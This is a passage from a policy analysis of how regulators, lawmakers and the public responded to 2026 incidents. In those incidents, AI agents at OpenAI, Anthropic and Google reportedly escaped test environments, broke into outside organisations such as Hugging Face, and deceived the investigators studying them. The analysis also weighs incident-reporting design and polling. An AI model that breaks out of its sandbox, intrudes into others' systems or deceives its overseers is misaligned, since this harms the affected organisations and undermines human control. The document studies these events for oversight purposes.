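The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has considerably more power than the outside investigators who examined OpenAI's records. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the steps it can take. The Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may include source code. It can then require a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

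Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can do. This conflicts with Christoph's account of the Act. But a recall would achieve little against a model that was never on sale, and a company can also switch to another model.

The Office has sent two sets of requests for information. The first went out within weeks of the Office gaining its powers on 2 August. MLex reports that it went to more than 30 companies worldwide, and Soares says it asked about security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. This looks like a routine check, and Christoph had suggested in May that the Office might begin with one. The summer's break-ins may still have influenced the questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's technology chief,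 Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The second set, in October, went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the break-ins themselves. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Office also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations.

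On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc's article of 6 December quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The EU had therefore not announced a formal case by then, although some earlier news reports had called the requests an investigation. A formal case might focus on whether the companies properly assessed the risks of their internal research, and would probably have to settle how far the research exemption reaches.

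The Act's reporting duty could be easier to enforce in another case. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. If the Commission is right that the Act required one, it would only have to show that OpenAI knew about the incident and did not report it. OpenAI could still argue that the exemption covered the test.

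The Office is small for its workload. Christoph cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since given the Office more to supervise, including AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office also receives complaints from the public and has a secure channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be particularly useful for incidents inside laboratories, which outsiders seldom see.

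### The response in Washington

Members of Congress began by writing letters. On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of the House of Representatives asked Anthropic to publish the logs of its three known intrusions and answer 17 questions within two weeks. In one question, they challenged Anthropic's claim that its models had believed the internet was simulated, asking whether the company had tested this, for example by rerunning the models under changed conditions, or had relied only on what the models wrote.

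Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to provide this information. The reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results. A week later, Anthropic published experiments of the kind the letter had asked about and withdrew its original explanation. The letter may have added pressure, but Anthropic might have done the same work without it.

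The White House also relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Fischer and Presta, commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

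NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance the day after the task force's first formal meeting. It recommends tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes work, and it creates channels for reporting near misses. These are sensible practices, and OpenAI might have avoided the Hugging Face attack if it had strengthened its controls before restarting its tests in July. But a task force's declaration is not a statute, and Fischer and Presta were still describing a gap in federal law on 30 November.

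Criminal law doesn't easily fill this gap. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that no person clearly meets this test when an agent acts on its own. This is close to Matthias's responsibility gap, but it applies only to criminal intent, so a victim might still sue the developer for negligence.

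The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can force companies to produce evidence. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

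The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. If it concentrates on deception, what the companies promised about safety will be important, much as the UnitedHealth lawsuit depends on what the insurer promised about doctors. That approach may fit the break-ins poorly, because most of the affected organisations were not relying on a developer's promises to its customers.

### Lawsuits over conversations

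Some of the strongest government action against an AI company has little to do with autonomy. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

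A chatbot in such a conversation only replies, and the user decides what to do next, so by most definitions it has very little autonomy. The severity of the alleged harm, the number of people who use ChatGPT and the involvement of children explain the suits better than autonomy does. The same state governments would probably have had no right to a report on the Hugging Face break-in, even if all three American reporting laws had been in force.

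The EU rules cover some harm from conversations. Signatories to the Code of Practice have 10 days to report a death if their model directly or indirectly led to it, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health. The duty to report doesn't depend on how autonomous the model was. However, a developer may find it hard to know that a conversation contributed to a suicide.

### GovAI's seven proposals

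GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report serious failures, let outsiders investigate them or share the lessons. Its brief makes seven recommendations, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of what each might achieve:

- **Include near misses.** OpenAI might have had to report some of the warning signs it saw before the Hugging Face attack.
- **Include training, testing and internal use.** Most of the known break-ins happened there, before any customer was involved.
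- **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** Neither the state laws nor the EU rules do this, so METR and its colleagues needed OpenAI's invitation.
- **Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator.** Hugging Face could see an intruder but did not know that OpenAI was running it.
- **Specify which data developers must keep.** Some of the agents' activity at OpenAI was missing because resets had erased it.
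- **Try out safe harbours.** These would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.
- **Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons.** Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and then found several intrusions.

Arnold and Llerena would also change what triggers the duty to report. A company cannot always tell without an investigation whether a model deceived it or whether an incident points to a greater danger. They argue that reports should start that investigation, so a law should not require a company to know the answer before it reports. In the Hugging Face case, which supports their argument, outsiders needed six days on site, and the help of AI agents to read the transcripts, before they could describe in any detail the deception by the agents under investigation.

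They also argue that the duty to report can be broad if the report is short. State laws currently require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Such a duty would burden companies relatively little, and regulators could keep the demanding requirements for grave cases. Regulators would need the power to investigate, since a short notice would not have revealed how OpenAI's staff handled the alert in June.

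### Candid reports and lawsuits

A candid incident report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep it vague or argue that the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

A simple invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that reporting an incident exposes a company to lawsuits and other costs of *L*. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the incident anyway with probability *p*, and the company then pays *L* plus a fine *F* for failing to report. Reporting is cheaper only if

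*L* < *p*(*L* + *F*), or *F* > *L*(1 − *p*) / *p*

If costs other than the fine are $10 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make reporting cheaper than not reporting. The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). At the same chance of discovery, that fine would make reporting cheaper only if the other costs were below about $333,000.

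The example leaves out reputation, repeat penalties and the honesty of staff, all of which can favour reporting. But it shows that lawmakers can encourage reporting by raising the fine, by making discovery more likely through whistleblower protection and rules on keeping logs, or by reducing the cost of reporting through a safe harbour.

The 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of deposit, which a developer would pay before joining a voluntary scheme and get back gradually as it took part in good faith.

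The EU currently offers weaker reassurance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This doesn't necessarily stop anyone from using the facts in it. Latham & Watkins warns that companies face large fines if they break the reporting rules, and may also face civil claims from users.

The main objection to safe harbours is that they could deprive victims of compensation or let a reckless company avoid punishment by confessing quickly. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the law protects. Keeping the report out of lawsuits would be a fairly limited concession, since a victim could still demand the underlying logs and question staff. Protecting the company from any claim over the incident would go much further. US law takes the limited approach with the NTSB's crash reports, and Uber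 cooperated enough for investigators to reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail. That precedent is encouraging, but the NTSB reports on other organisations' accidents, and an AI developer would be reporting on its own.

A safe harbour should also lapse if the report is misleading. Otherwise a company could leave out the worst fact, as Cruise did, and claim protection for the rest.

### Open models and smaller developers

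Most reporting rules concentrate on the largest developers and models. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses many risks from agents. A threshold based on training compute doesn't account for whether someone has connected a model to a bank account and left it running. They would base the rules on autonomy, tool use and the setting in which people use the agent. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

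Anyone can download and run an open model, and the original developer cannot see what they do with it, so a reporting duty on the developer alone would produce few reports. Matias and Zhang want the duty to extend to everyone in the chain, including the companies that build agents from a model and those that deploy them. This would fit cases in which the deployer chose how much supervision an agent had.

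EU policy is moving towards lighter rules for smaller companies. Under the Code of Practice, small and medium-sized enterprises may be exempt from some reporting commitments. Orrick reports that the Digital Omnibus extends simpler rules to a new group of companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Lighter rules make sense because a company with ten staff cannot easily keep someone on call to meet a two-day deadline, but its agent could still cause serious damage. A short form and a longer deadline would probably suit such a company better than a complete exemption.

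### The case against broader duties

Broader reporting duties could leave officials with more reports than they can review, and they could miss a serious case while working through them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to report 20,000 of the episodes of unexpected behaviour they were reportedly examining in September 2026, spending two hours on each would take officials 40,000 hours, which is a year's work for more than 20 full-time staff.

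A duty to report what goes wrong in tests could also discourage testing, since a company that runs fewer or gentler tests will find less misbehaviour to report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this risk and suggest setting minimum testing requirements, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by testing less thoroughly. Such requirements would be another burden, and regulators would have to keep revising them as models change.

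Short deadlines may also force engineers to write to regulators before they have contained an agent. Detailed reports can reveal trade secrets or unrepaired security weaknesses, and a government office that stores many of them would attract hackers. Opponents can add that the Hugging Face break-in became public, led to an outside investigation and changed how both companies work, although no legal duty clearly applied.

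Two incidents weaken this last argument. OpenAI published its account after the victim had announced the intrusion. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

The practical objections mostly concern how the duty is designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* separates several design choices, including which incidents count, who receives the reports, whether they are anonymous and what happens afterwards. A law could require a brief notice within days when an agent enters another organisation's systems, but only periodic totals for minor near misses. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Regulators could then see whether near misses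 were becoming more common without reading about each one, but they would still depend on each company to count them honestly.

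## Surveys of public concern about autonomous AI

Voters' worries may be one reason officials investigate AI companies. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and large majorities support independent safety standards. It is less clear whether autonomy in particular worries them, or whether their worries lead officials to act.

### How worried people are

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly.

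Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their everyday lives, while 34% expected the opposite.

Opinion varies considerably between countries. In a 32-country survey for Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that products and services using AI make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries. Stanford HAI finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

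### Whether autonomy is the worry

In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern, by 52% to 33%, even though OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A survey that asks people to pick only their biggest worry can make this concern look small, because someone can worry about autonomous agents but worry more about criminals.

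*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" is a vague goal that few people would reject. It could mean that a person approves every action, or only that someone can switch the system off.

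Questions about particular decisions are more informative. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 1,397 adults in March what they would want if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The pollsters interpret this as a lack of trust in AI. But the question did not say that the AI alone was more accurate than the AI and a doctor together, so some people may have thought that two checks were better than one.

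The same poll found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules. Responses to the military questions also suggest that people object more when AI moves from gathering information to choosing what to do. Americans were almost evenly split on the military using AI for surveillance (45% in favour, 44% against), but opposed using it to select targets by 51% to 36%. Some of that difference must be due to the stakes, since choosing the wrong target can kill someone.

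In a YouGov poll (2024), 45% of Americans did not trust AI to provide accurate information, 55% did not trust it to make unbiased decisions and 62% did not trust it to make ethical ones. But people may have been reacting to the word "ethical" rather than to the idea of a machine deciding alone.

None of these questions changes only the amount of autonomy, but a survey experiment could. A pollster could describe the same refused disability benefit to everyone, but tell a random third that an official decided, another third that software recommended the refusal and an official approved it, and the rest that software decided alone. If the last group were much more likely to want an outside review, autonomy would be the likely reason. The pollster could repeat the experiment with a job application, or with an agent that spends its user's money.

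Human review also doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. In one experiment on supervision, people who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked still approved 40% of those that went too far. Poll respondents who ask for human review probably imagine more careful reviewers than these.

### Before and after the July disclosures

If the agent incidents changed public opinion, the same question should get different answers before and after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The closest pair of polls asked about the pace of AI, one seven weeks before the disclosure (YouGov, 2026) and the other within a week after it (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac asked the same question about harm in March and September. Two further comparisons use an April survey about trust in AI (YouGov, 2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which repeats a question from 2023.

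| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65%, 29 May–1 June | 63%, 25–27 July |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
| Does not trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | 64%, 31 March–2 April | 73%, 25–27 July |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September |
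| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September |

The first two comparisons show no increase in concern. Small samples could hide a modest one, however. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) gives the September sample as 1,202, which implies a margin of about 3.6 points if Quinnipiac used a similar method. The margin for the change between the two polls is then

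√(3.3² + 3.6²) ≈ 4.9 points

The measured change was a fall of two points, so the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The July incidents cannot explain this increase because they happened later. Fear of job losses is a plausible reason, since the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

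The clearest change was in trust in AI to make ethical decisions, which fell from 23% in April to 11% in July, far too large a drop to be sampling error. But people could choose between four degrees of trust in the April survey, while YouGov reported the July answers only as trust or no trust. If the July poll offered a plain yes or no, some people who would have chosen "a fair amount" in April may have said no. The break-in at Hugging Face could also have reduced trust, and these two polls aren't enough to separate the explanations.

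By September, leaders of AI companies were also publicly calling for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders note. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) uses a poll from 18–21 September, shortly after those warnings. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings. Any rise in concern that month may have had more to do with what prominent people said than with the incidents.

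Party politics probably mattered too. Conservatives' level of concern about human extinction is almost the same as in 2023, but it should have risen if the break-ins had simply frightened everyone. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and some of his supporters may have followed his lead.

Longer-running surveys also show little change since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. It was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in late June 2026. Ipsos describes the same pattern internationally, with a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change afterwards.

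### Other worries

Concerns about jobs and privacy are at least as common as concerns about agents. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the United States. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% were concerned about the effects on children's development and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

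Most polls cover these worries in separate questions, so the results don't show which one leads a person to want more regulation. In March, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A parent worried about chatbots, a truck driver worried about being replaced and a programmer worried about rogue agents could all have given that answer.

### How wording changes the answer

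Questions about human extinction produce very different results depending on how pollsters phrase them:

| What respondents said | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% | April 2023 |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | May–June 2026 |
| If anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone on Earth will die | 22% | May–June 2026 |

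The first figure is from Quinnipiac, and the second is from YouGov (2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults. The third is from the magazine *The Argument*'s survey of 3,008 registered voters, which Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The last is from YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June.

The different dates explain only part of the gap. When YouGov repeated its 2023 question in September 2026, the same month as Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Both figures were well below Quinnipiac's 73% for all adults. "Could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "will cause the end". People can also reasonably be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely.

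Questions about the pace of AI give more consistent results, but the answer options still matter. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so in February, close to the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, which 16% did, and only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone chose one of the three speeds, and 8% chose "too slow", though some of them may have had no firm opinion.

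Pollsters can also prompt respondents to worry. A questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could "become uncontrollable by humans", and then mentioned experts who disagree. This is a fair way to find out what people think after a short briefing, but a poor way to measure how many were already worried.

Poll questions that mention a policy's drawbacks are a tougher test of support for it. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), an advocacy group paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. When Quinnipiac asked in September about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. But most respondents to these polls think AI is moving too fast, so many of them may have seen a slowdown as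 a benefit.

### From concern to scrutiny

These polls show strong demand for outside scrutiny, but they cannot show that regulators acted because of it. Politicians have more reason to act on issues that decide votes, and AI was not such an issue in early summer. In *The Argument*'s poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two. This group made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

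Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet the White House still relied mainly on voluntary commitments from developers. The federal government had not yet passed a compulsory reporting law, though it probably would have if public concern translated directly into rules.

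The timing also makes public opinion an unlikely trigger. Concern in the United States has been high since 2023 and has barely changed, so it can't by itself explain why the letters from Congress and the independent investigation at OpenAI came within weeks of the July disclosures. It could still have made those responses more likely, because officials who act on such disclosures can expect most voters to approve.

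Outside scrutiny can also increase public concern. Investigations and warnings make news, which may worry people who had not thought much about AI agents. If concern rises after an official inquiry opens, the inquiry could be part of the cause.

The state lawsuits over ChatGPT's conversations match public opinion more closely than most of the other responses do, because many voters worry about technology's effects on children. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have a direct reason to notice such worries. By contrast, the EU's AI Office sent companies its first requests soon after the law gave it enforcement powers. Those requests were apparently routine and did not depend on a change in public opinion.
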